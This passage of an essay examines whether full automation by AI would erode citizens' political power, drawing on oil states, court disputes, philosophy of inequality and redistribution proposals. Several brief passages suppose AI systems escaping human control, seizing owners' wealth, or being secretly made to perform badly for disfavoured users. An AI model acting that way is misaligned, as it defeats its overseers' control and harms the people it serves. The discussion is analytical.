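Some historical evidence supports this theory. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, cites Aidt and Jensen's study of Europe between 1820 and 1938, which found that countries tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high. The paper's other example, Bismarck, fits less well. He introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party, so the threat won German workers benefits but not more power.

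Other explanations emphasise states' need for their citizens more than their fear of revolt. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of the research, von Knebel (2026) doubts that this fear was the main cause of democratisation, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He notes that most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes. Industry also needed educated workers, though a single factory owner gained little by paying for schools. The political scientist Carles Boix points to industrialisation, which changed where people lived and worked but also raised living standards. If higher living standards were a large part of why democracy spread, automation might not reverse it.

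### What automation would take away

Trammell and Patel attribute to the researcher Ben Garfinkel the argument that people would lose political power once they lost their economic power. The full argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary people have political power partly because rulers and owners need their work, taxes and military service.
2. Automation removes those needs.
3. It also makes force cheaper and gives owners more to lose from elections.
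4. Laws and customs can't protect citizens' power for long without those needs behind them.

A government that taxes its citizens' work has a financial reason to educate them. If it spends $200,000 on a child's education and the child later pays $500,000 in tax, it gains from funding the school even if it cares nothing for the child. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this reason disappears if AI does the child's future job. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer earn anything by paying for them.

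Soldiers and officials also matter because they can refuse orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the troops carried out their orders slowly, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government also can't do too much harm to the people it recruits its forces from. An automated army would remove both limits unless its designers built in some other check.

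Automation would also change how much the elite stands to lose from elections. In the earlier example, suppose it cuts citizens' income before taxes from 40 to 5. If voters still wanted to end up with 55, elections would cost the elite 50 a year instead of 15. The elite would then have reason to spend far more on repression, while surveillance and drones made repression cheaper. If a revolution had no chance of success, the elite wouldn't need to offer citizens anything.

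The conflict would be much milder if voters wanted a comfortable income rather than a fixed share of output. Paying every American $50,000 a year would cost about $17 trillion, or roughly 6% of output in an economy ten times the size of today's. Owners who could keep most of the other 94% would have little reason to risk a fight over elections. But they would have to trust voters not to ask for more later. Citizens originally had the same problem trusting the elite to keep its promises, and getting the vote solved it.

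### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the closest existing example of states that don't need their citizens' work. Producing oil takes few workers, and the government can fund itself from oil revenue instead of taxing wages. Political scientists call such countries rentier states.

Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. He also thought that oil-based growth didn't bring the changes in education and work that usually help democracy.

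Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that countries with oil differ from others in many ways that could explain the pattern. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their oil income grew. In some of their tests, more oil went with more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that these long averages hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After many governments nationalised the industry, oil did seem to make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. If this is right, the danger depends on whether the profits go to the state or to private companies. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did, so a government that took over those companies might create the same obstacle to democracy.

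Governments with similar oil income treat their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

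Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. Omanis had some leverage even though the state didn't need their work, so they were able to get health care, but not control of the government. Drago and Laine doubt that such leverage would protect people from a state with advanced AI. Rulers could take the benefits back once the threat passed, and better surveillance and armed drones might prevent another threat from forming.

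Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' sources of revenue look like those of oil and mining states. This is a poor warning sign, because countries with very different politics can have similar shares of revenue from natural resources. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Yet Norway is a democracy, with an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

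Timing probably explains more, since Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, which would also be democracies before the wealth from AI arrived. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its workers, so its example can't show whether citizens would keep power in a state that no longer needed their work.

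The table compares an oil state with a fully automated one that lives on taxes from AI companies.

| | Oil state | State funded by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Need for citizens' work | Low for oil, normal for most other things | Low for nearly everything |
| Army and administration | People | Mostly machines |
| How long the income lasts | Until the oil or the demand for it runs out | No natural end |
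| Can the source of income move abroad? | No | Yes, as owners build new data centres and factories |
| Who receives the profits | Usually the government | Private owners, minus taxes |

Most of these differences are bad for citizens. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries partly because oil won't last, but a state with AI wouldn't have that reason to invest in its people.

The mobility of AI wealth is harder to judge. Von Knebel summarises Boix's theory that owners tolerate democracy more easily if they can move their wealth, because the threat of leaving limits how much voters can tax them. Von Knebel thinks AI wealth may be stuck in place like oil. Trammell and Patel expect the opposite, since automated factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. If they are right, owners would have less reason to abolish elections, but voters would also find it harder to tax them through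 elections.

### Whether votes and courts would last

Elections can protect people whose work nobody needs. Retired people do no paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks that today's welfare states are unaffordable but that governments can't dismantle them because of how voters would react. This is evidence against the fourth premise, but it is weaker than it looks because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would resist the cuts too. If nobody worked, pensioners would no longer have a large group of allies whose work the state needed.

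Research on how democracies fail supports both sides. Von Knebel cites Boese and colleagues, who found that economic development makes a country less likely to start sliding towards autocracy. Once the slide has begun, development no longer helps prevent a breakdown, and only about a fifth of democracies avoid one. Rich democracies may therefore be safe for a long time and then fail quickly.

Governments could keep holding elections that decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Neither citizens nor the people they elected would understand the decisions well enough to change them. Citizens could use their own AI advisers to follow what the government was doing, so the danger depends a lot on whether those advisers are as good as the government's and act in their users'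 interests.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to be easier after automation, but this depends on democracy surviving, so it isn't evidence that democracy would last. Easier redistribution could even give owners another reason to oppose elections, since voters would lose less by taxing them heavily.

Trammell and Patel also suggest that citizens could have leverage through their ability to cause harm. Power may come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", they write, and automation would take away only the first. In their example, a worker threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but they think a society could, with some imagination, give people enough power to demand a say without letting them cause a catastrophe. They compare this to going to the gym after machines have taken over physical work.

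Replacing strikes with the threat of releasing a virus would be harder than the comparison suggests. Strikes give the most power to causes with wide support, because they work only if many people join. A single person can release a virus, so the threat would give the most power to whoever is reckless enough to carry it out. The virus would also kill the citizens it was supposed to protect. Drones might be a better example. Von Knebel mentions forecasts that autonomous weapons will become widely available, but he also notes that this would arm dangerous groups. Governments would have good reasons to prevent it and might have much better weapons themselves. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz says Kulveit expects people's share of the capacity for violence to fall to zero along with their share of capital.

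### Who would rule if citizens did not

The owners of AI companies wouldn't automatically gain the power that citizens lost. A data centre is valuable to its owner only if police and courts stop other people from taking it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003. It then broke up his oil company, Yukos, and a state-owned company acquired most of its assets.

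The US government had its own dispute with an AI company in 2026. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new language. It refused, and on 3 March he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

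Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts disagreed about the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

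On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

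The dispute shows that the American government can punish an AI company, but not yet that it can force one to accept its terms. Much of what the appeals court allowed was the government's refusal to buy a product whose terms it disliked, which any customer can do. Judge Lin stopped a much broader use of state power, which would have barred contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But it didn't accept Hegseth's terms, and it grew enormously over the same months and listed its shares in November.

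Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance and autonomous weapons also acted as a check on the government for citizens, as refusals by soldiers and officials used to. A government would need these tools to stop depending on people. The check lasts only if no other capable supplier agrees to the government's terms. Competition between AI companies lowers prices for customers, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a company that will do what it wants.

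Governments could also come to depend on AI companies. If an army ran on one company's models, the company could threaten to withdraw them. Carvalho adds that a company could secretly make its AI work badly for people it disliked, and they would struggle to prove it. In his scenario, companies gain this power after governments, desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries, have brought them into the security state with public money, protection from spies and lighter regulation. Neither voters nor competitors could easily control the resulting partnership. It would be hard to tell whether officials or owners were in charge, and citizens might notice little difference between the two.

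### Whether property rights would survive

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that anyone would end up owning most of an automated economy. He finds it odd to imagine that people would still control AI so capable, and that it would still obey the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that such an AI would escape human control. If people did keep control and there was plenty of everything, he expects their ideas about property would change considerably.

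Trammell and Patel answer part of this objection. They ask what would happen to inequality if capital drove growth and existing fortunes survived, but they don't claim that property law will stay the same, and they recommend changing it through heavy taxes on capital. They think the main reason to keep private property after full automation would be to spread power. Otherwise, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and share the income equally.

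But Thompson's objection still makes an oligarchy of human owners less likely. It would require AI that is good enough to replace nearly every worker, yet obedient enough to protect its owners' property from other people and from the AI systems themselves. If people learn to make AI reliably obedient, property could become more secure than ever, because machines would enforce the law without tiring or taking bribes. If they don't, the distribution of wealth among people may not matter much, because AI systems could take that wealth.

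Even obedient AI systems might need some way to hold money and sign contracts. Mowshowitz thinks that if the law let them own property, they would eventually own all of it, because they would be the best investors. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. People would keep legal title, but they might not understand what their companies were doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise them closely.

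AI owners could also lose their leverage over the state. A government that can't build advanced AI has to bargain with the people who can, which gives those people leverage much like that of skilled workers today. If AI systems could design their own successors and run their own data centres, a government could take over the machines without the owners' help. The owners would then depend on the same courts and elections as everyone else.

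## Whether extreme inequality is harmful if everyone is well off

Even if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else could be richer than today's rich, because a tiny share of a large enough economy is a lot of money. Mowshowitz asks why we should care that one man has a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He says he would gladly live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and did not age.

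### How small a share would be enough

In *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander calculates that if the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in shares today will become $2.5 million. People with no savings would stay as well off as they are now if 1% of all wealth went to them, or 0.0001% after million-fold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects redistribution to reach these levels. In an earlier post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

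In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate that if the world economy doubled about six times, 5% of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, this would take about 210 years. They cite an estimate that output could double every year, or even every month, once machines matched human abilities.

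L Rudolf L, in the essay on capital after AGI, made a similar calculation about American billionaires. If they gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. The arithmetic is right. Eight billion gifts of $500,000 cost $4,000 trillion, which is 1% of $400,000 trillion. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, so the billionaires would have to start with $6.1 trillion, roughly what they had when he wrote. The doublings would take four years if their wealth doubled every three months, but about 227 years if it grew by 5% a year.

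Ending extreme poverty would take far less. According to 80,000 Hours, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Paying each of them another $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year. After four doublings, the billionaires could cover that by giving away 1% of their wealth each year.

The rich could afford these sums, but that doesn't mean they would pay them. The $880 billion is only about 0.8% of today's world output, yet nobody pays it. Most of the redistribution Alexander counts goes to other Americans, and L Rudolf L expects governments to find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens.

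Bostrom and colleagues point out that in a very rich world it might hardly matter whether the rich give 0.1% or 10%, as long as they give something. So even someone who cares only about poverty has a reason to care about the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 70% chance of giving nothing. The chance that everyone else gets nothing is then 70% with one owner, but 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%, with 20 equally rich owners who decide independently. If only one of the 20 gave, he would have to give 20 times as large a fraction of his fortune as a sole owner would to provide the same amount, but that could still be a small fraction. Real owners would influence each other, so the risk would be higher than 0.08%, but probably still much lower than with one owner.

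### A million dollars a year, in three versions

Suppose one person owns nearly all the machines in a country of ten million people, and everyone else receives $1 million a year. This income could come from three sources. In the first case, it is a gift that the owner can stop at any time. In the second, the law requires the owner to pay it, and courts enforce that law. In the third, each of the others owns $10 million of shares that return 10% a year. If their shares together make up 1% of the total, the owner's shares are worth $9.9 quadrillion.

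People can buy the same things in all three versions, but they are not equally secure or equally free to use the money.

| | Gift | Legal right | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the money? | The owner | Whoever can change the law | The government, or an owner who controls the company |
| What if a recipient criticises the owner? | She may lose her income | She keeps it | She keeps it |
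| Could she raise a large sum now? | No | Perhaps, by borrowing against future payments | Yes, by selling shares |
| Would her income grow with the economy? | If the owner wishes | If the law says so | If her shares do well and she reinvests |

If a journalist learned that the owner had committed a crime, in the first version she could lose everything she lives on by publishing the story. Even if the owner is tolerant and would never punish her, she can't be sure of that, so she might keep quiet. In the second version she can publish safely, unless the owner also has enough influence to change the law. In the third she could also sell her shares and start a newspaper.

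Shares have weaknesses too. If the owner controls the company, he could stop paying dividends or sell its machines cheaply to another company he owns, unless a court stopped him. Shares in companies the owner doesn't control therefore protect people best. People who spend their whole return will also fall behind. If the owner's capital grows by 10% a year and theirs doesn't, their share of total capital will fall from 1% to about 0.1% in 24 years.

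Trammell and Patel's main reason for keeping private property after full automation is that it spreads power in this way. The size of the holdings also matters. If ten million people together owned 1% of the machines, they would be more independent than people who live on gifts, but they could not outbid or outvote the owner of the other 99%.

### Having enough, being free and standing as equals

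In *On Inequality* (2015), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that economic inequality is not wrong in itself. "What is morally important is that each should have enough," he writes. On this view, the owner's quadrillions are not a problem in any of the three versions, because $1 million a year is surely enough. If the gift in the first version might stop, a follower of Frankfurt could still object to that insecurity, though not to the gap, because people need enough for a whole lifetime.

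Philip Pettit's theory gives a different reason to object to the gift: people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, which philosophers call non-domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, the first version would be wrong even if the owner always paid everyone. Frank Lovett, who shares Pettit's view, argues that people are dominated if they depend for their basic needs on someone who can arbitrarily refuse to help.

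The political scientist Robert Taylor thinks this view is too hostile to private charity. He argues in HistPhil (2019) that officials who can attach conditions to welfare may have more arbitrary power over poor people than private donors usually do. Pettit and Lovett favour an unconditional basic income partly because they recognise this danger. Taylor's point is a good warning about the second version, since a legal right with many conditions could leave people dependent on whoever judges whether they meet them. It doesn't help the first version much. About 89% of Americans give to charity in a typical year, so a person whom one donor refuses can often try another, but a person who depends on a single owner can't.

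One reply to Pettit is that people with $1 million a year might not care much about power. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people do want some. Most of us would rather be certain of controlling our own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If so, giving one person power over everyone makes people worse off on average, just as giving one person all the money would.

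The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes egalitarians who want people to have equal shares of some good from those who want people to relate to each other as equals. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) defends the second view. Anderson criticises philosophers who think the purpose of equality is to compensate people for bad luck, because their theories treat recipients as objects of pity. She thinks the purpose is to end oppression and create a community of equals, whose members make claims on each other as citizens.

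On Anderson's view, the gift is the worst version because people receive it as the owner's inferiors. A legal right is better because people can claim it without asking anyone for a favour. But neither the right nor the shares would be enough if the owner controlled the law. Some of her critics go further and argue that people can't remain social equals for long when their wealth is extremely unequal. That seems plausible when one person has about a billion times as much as anyone else.

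Mowshowitz's position is closer to Pettit's and Anderson's than his remark about Andromeda suggests. He accepts the inequality only if the political system is stable, and he thinks people are often right to fear great wealth because it turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says he can no longer claim, as he used to, that technology billionaires don't use their money to gain power. This leaves open whether anyone could own galaxies without also gaining power over people who own far less.

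### Whether it hurts to have less than others

Some people might be unhappy to have less than others even if they were rich and free. Alexander concedes that having a neighbour who will always be richer could grate. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks inequality is itself the problem, and would find it hard to justify even if everyone else had $10 million a year.

The evidence gives this view little support. Mowshowitz cites a recent review of many studies, published in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. But such research can only cover societies that have existed. The highest income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could produce one of about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

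The effect would also depend on whom people compare themselves with. In the three versions above, everyone except the owner has the same income, so people who compare themselves with their neighbours might feel less envy than they do today. But the owner could still outbid everyone else for things that are hard to make more of, such as the world's most beautiful beach.

### Why it could be a catastrophe

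People who call extreme inequality catastrophic even if everyone is well off mostly worry that it would be permanent, that it would end ambition, and that a few people would shape the long-term future according to their own values. Envy and expensive beachfront property wouldn't be enough to make it one of the worst things that could happen.

Most unjust societies have eventually changed, but one run by AI might not. L Rudolf L cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Nobody would want to rely on these, and an automated state might survive some of them. 80,000 Hours adds that dictators have always died, but AI systems could keep governing by a dead ruler's values. Mowshowitz expects a world this advanced to have cured ageing, so the owners might not die of old age. If only one great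 power remained, no foreign enemy could overthrow it.

It is far from certain that anyone could keep power this way, but a small chance of a very long regime can matter more than a short one that is certain. A 5% chance of a 10,000-year regime amounts to 500 expected years, more than twelve times as long as a regime that is certain to last 40 years.

L Rudolf L is especially worried that AI would leave less room for ambition. Today, people with little money can sometimes beat people with a lot, because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it easily. L Rudolf L attributes this to SpaceX's intense culture and exceptional staff. If AI systems were the best engineers, anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies as they liked, and newcomers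 with more talent than money would lose the advantage that talent gives them today. People might then be important because of something a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI.

Social mobility isn't always valuable, though. If everyone drew a stranger's name from an urn and took over that person's wealth, mobility would be perfect but the gap between rich and poor would not change. People could also compete for status that comes from something other than wealth. Alexander mentions Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton, who are admired for much more than their money, and L Rudolf L thinks politics may be the career AI affects least.

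A fixed ranking by wealth might therefore be bearable in a rich society. Losing the outsiders who change how things are done would be worse, because they help a society find its mistakes.

Concentrated power could also make moral mistakes harder to correct. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. If many people share power, some of them will probably question what everyone else believes. A few rulers might too, but they would have less varied experience to draw on, and nobody could make them listen.

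Bostrom and colleagues offer some reassurance with the example of a ruler who cares mostly about what people want to eat and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy, this ruler allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. In a rich enough economy, ending it costs so little that even slight concern for animals is enough reason to do it. In the same way, a few owners could satisfy many other people's values at almost no cost.

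This works for values that take few resources to satisfy and that the owners don't oppose. It wouldn't protect a religion the owners hated, even if its followers needed very little. It also leaves the owners to decide what to do with nearly everything else. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may not mind that. But if the resources of other stars could support vast numbers of good lives, one person's poor choice could waste most of that potential, even while everyone on Earth lived in luxury.

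### What concentration might improve

80,000 Hours also considers ways concentrated power could help. A company with no rivals would be under less pressure to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, there would be no war between great powers. If only one group had the most dangerous technology, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons.

The reply is that regulation, agreements between countries and better safety research could also reduce these risks, and that the struggle to become the only power might make them worse in the meantime. A company that expects the winner to own everything has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, and a country that expects the same might attack first. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would, overall, increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

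Having fewer people control dangerous technology also brings these benefits, and those people don't need to own most of the wealth. A single, closely regulated AI developer would have no rival to race against even if every citizen owned an equal share of it.

Another possible benefit is less repression. Autocrats silence critics partly because they fear losing power, so rulers who could never lose it might leave people alone. But rulers can also repress people out of spite or ideology. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and a secure ruler with similar beliefs would face even fewer obstacles.

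The people who ended up in charge might also be unusually competent or well-meaning. 80,000 Hours doubts this, since people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. This objection is weaker for people who gain power through wealth, because they may have become extremely rich by founding a successful company or inheriting shares in one. But even good owners would have little reason to keep their promises once nobody could hold them to account, and their heirs might be very different.

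### If the money never comes

All of this assumes that everyone is well off. If people lose their wages and nobody shares the gains with them, the harm is ordinary poverty, which is bad even on Frankfurt's view because people would not have enough. Mowshowitz says that people without capital or valuable work would have to live on redistribution or charity, or else die. He thinks a very small tax would be enough to support them, but someone would still have to collect it.

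Carvalho describes what he calls a tail risk, in which most people become destitute. He argues that once owners no longer need workers, they have no incentive to support a basic income, and they might withdraw into isolated households served by machines. He also thinks the economy might not boom. People who can't compete with AI might stop learning skills, and output could shrink if their productivity collapsed. Calculations about sharing a tiny fraction of a vast economy would then not apply.

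Many people could also become poor while the economy was still growing. An economy growing 10% a year takes 48 years to grow 100-fold. Alexander accepts that a very large group might suffer before then, and advises people to have savings. But the $25,000 that would grow to $2.5 million is only five months' pay for someone who earns $60,000 a year. If she loses her job early, she may have to spend those savings before they can grow.

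## Ways to spread income and ownership

A worker who loses her job to AI before her savings have grown will need either income from somewhere else or a share of the capital that replaced her. A government could provide the income by taxing the owners of machines and paying everyone, or provide the capital by giving people some of the machines. It could also leave income and ownership alone and limit what rich people can buy, for instance by capping political donations.

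| Measure | What it does | Part of the argument it breaks | Who must agree | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Shares income | None, but it replaces lost wages | Legislature | Repeal, or payments that lag behind growth |
| Tax on consumption | Shares income | None, but it can fund a basic income | Legislature | Repeal |
| Antitrust | Shares income through lower prices | A few firms keep the profits | Regulators and courts | Firms merge again or pull ahead |
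| Windfall clause | Shares income | A few owners get the profits | Each company | Profits move to a company that never signed |
| Progressive tax on capital | Shares income or ownership | Concentration lasts | Legislature, probably in many countries | Repeal, or owners move their capital |
| Inheritance tax | Shares ownership | Concentration lasts | Legislature | Repeal, trusts or much longer lives |
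| Public fund | Shares ownership | There are few owners | Legislature | The government sells the shares or keeps the income |
| Capital for every person | Shares ownership | There are few owners | Legislature | People sell, or the government takes it back |
| Access to private investments | Shares ownership | Concentration lasts | Legislature and regulators | New rules |
| Founder's pledge | Shares ownership | There are few owners | Each founder | The founder changes his mind |
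| Minimum spending rule | Limits saving | Concentration lasts | Legislature | Repeal, or "spending" that is really investment |
| Limits on political money | Limits what wealth can buy | Money becomes political power | Legislature and, in the US, the Supreme Court | A later law or ruling |

Most of these measures need a legislature that voters still control. Shared ownership is probably harder to undo than shared income. A legislature can stop a payment by leaving it out of the budget, but it would have to confiscate property from millions of people to take back their shares.

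### Basic income and the taxes that could fund it

A universal basic income is a regular payment that everyone gets without conditions. In their survey of policies for an automated economy, Growiec and colleagues report that trials have mostly found improvements in well-being and small effects on how much people work, but no country has adopted one permanently. If output grew by 10% a year, a fixed payment's share of output would fall by about 90% in 24 years.

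With few wages left to tax, governments would have to tax something else. Trammell and Patel mainly recommend a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. To stop concentration completely, the tax has to cancel the whole gap in returns between large fortunes and everyone else's savings. If large fortunes grow by 8% a year and everyone else's savings by 4%, the tax must take about 4% of the large fortunes every year. In the earlier example with 50% returns and a 20-point gap, it would have to take about 20%.

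A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whether they spent now or in thirty years. But an owner who spends 1% of her fortune pays tax only on that 1%, so capital would still end up with those who save most. Higher rates for bigger spenders would help, though Trammell and Patel warn that owners might put off spending if they expected a later government to cut the rate.

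Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on wealth. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend before they died. They propose taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. The rate would have to be high, since the tax applies only once a generation. Over 30 years, a fortune growing by 8% a year triples relative to one growing by 4%, and undoing that lead would take a tax of about 68%. If people stopped dying of old age, the government might never collect the tax.

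Land is the easiest thing to tax, because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. But a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than the income they generate, or nobody would want to own them. If they generated 5% of national income, and the government took all of it and divided it equally among everyone, the poorer half of the population would receive only 2.5% of national income.

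### Which taxes work before and after full automation

Jackson and Kanik model an economy in which AI replaces some workers and raises the pay of the engineers who build it, and calculate how much a government would have to tax the engineers to compensate the workers. The simplest version has only these two groups, in equal numbers. When AI is *A* times as productive as when companies first adopted it, the replaced workers earn 1/√*A* of their old pay and the engineers earn √*A* times theirs. The tax rate on the engineers' pay that would restore the workers' old pay is then 1/√*A* − 1/*A*.

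| AI productivity (*A*) | Workers' pay before transfers | Engineers' pay before tax | Tax that restores workers' old pay | Tax that makes pay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 5 | 16% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 9% | 49.5% |

The first tax peaks at 25% and then falls, because the engineers eventually earn so much that a small share of their pay is enough. A tax meant to share the gains equally has to keep rising. A government therefore has to choose between these goals before it can tell whether to raise or lower taxes as AI improves.

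Jackson and Kanik find that if one company has a monopoly on AI, taxing its profit can't fully compensate workers at first, because their wages start falling as soon as companies adopt AI, while the profit is still tiny. In their simulation, the profit covers workers' losses only once AI is about six times as productive as when it was first adopted. Until then, the government has to tax engineers too to compensate workers fully.

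Jackson and Kanik also find that capping the monopolist's price at the competitive level, or taxing away its whole profit, leaves workers better off than a partial profit tax, because output is higher. The result for the full tax is less convincing because they assume that the company chooses the competitive level of output, although a company that can keep none of its profit has no reason to prefer one level to another. The result for the price cap doesn't depend on that assumption.

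The model has no owners of machines, so it is more useful for the transition than for an economy in which capital earns nearly everything. Growiec and colleagues, who cover that later stage, conclude that the two policies most likely to reduce inequality lastingly are giving everyone capital and paying a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and linked to capital income. They rank a token tax, which charges for each piece of text or other data an AI model processes, as the least effective. It could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run because so few people own AI, but in their framework AI software eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing.

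A tax on AI profits becomes more useful over time in Jackson and Kanik's paper because their monopolist can keep charging more than its costs, while a tax on AI becomes useless in the paper by Growiec and colleagues because they assume that AI software stops being scarce. The choice of tax therefore depends partly on whether rivals keep catching up with the leading AI companies. A real token tax might stay useful for longer than the framework suggests, because producing tokens takes computing power and the tax would therefore fall partly on chips.

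Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal called *Plan A*, in which countries would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and pay everyone a dividend from the permit sales. Companies would pay before building, which would make the charge harder to evade than a later tax. But countries would have to agree on the cap, and the zones where companies could build would need close inspection.

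### A public fund that owns a fifth of the capital

Suppose a public fund owns 20% of all capital in an economy with a capital share of 0.95. The fund receives 0.95 × 20%, or 19%, of national income. If it pays this out equally, the poorer half of the population gets 9.5% of national income.

In the table at the start, automation cut the poorer half's share of income from 13% to 3%. If every owner gave up a fifth of their capital to create the fund, the poorer half would receive about 2.5% of income from its wages and remaining capital, plus the 9.5% from the fund. That total of 12% is close to its share today, although private owners would still hold most capital.

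The difficulty is keeping the fund at 20%. Suppose capital returns 10% a year, private owners spend 30% of their return and reinvest the rest, and people spend whatever the fund pays them. Private capital then grows by 7% a year, while a fund that pays out its entire return doesn't grow.

| Part of its return the fund pays out | Poorer half's payout at first, as a share of national income | Fund's share of capital after 30 years | Poorer half's payout after 30 years |
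|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 12% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 20% | 2.9% |

The fund keeps its share only if it pays out no more of its return than private owners spend of theirs. Such a fund pays less at first than one that pays out a larger part of its return, but its payments grow with the economy and become the larger of the two after about 18 years. Until then, the lower payments would be hard on people who had just lost their wages.

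A government could avoid this choice by adding new capital to the fund. In the example, a yearly levy of 1.4% on private capital would keep the fund at 20% even if the fund paid out its whole return. Companies could pay the levy in new shares instead of cash.

A fund also gives a lot of power to whoever controls it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half to help with a budget deficit. A fund's managers could use its shareholder votes to control companies. If a government used those votes to reward its friends, power would be no more widely shared, even though more people owned the companies on paper.

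### Capital for every person

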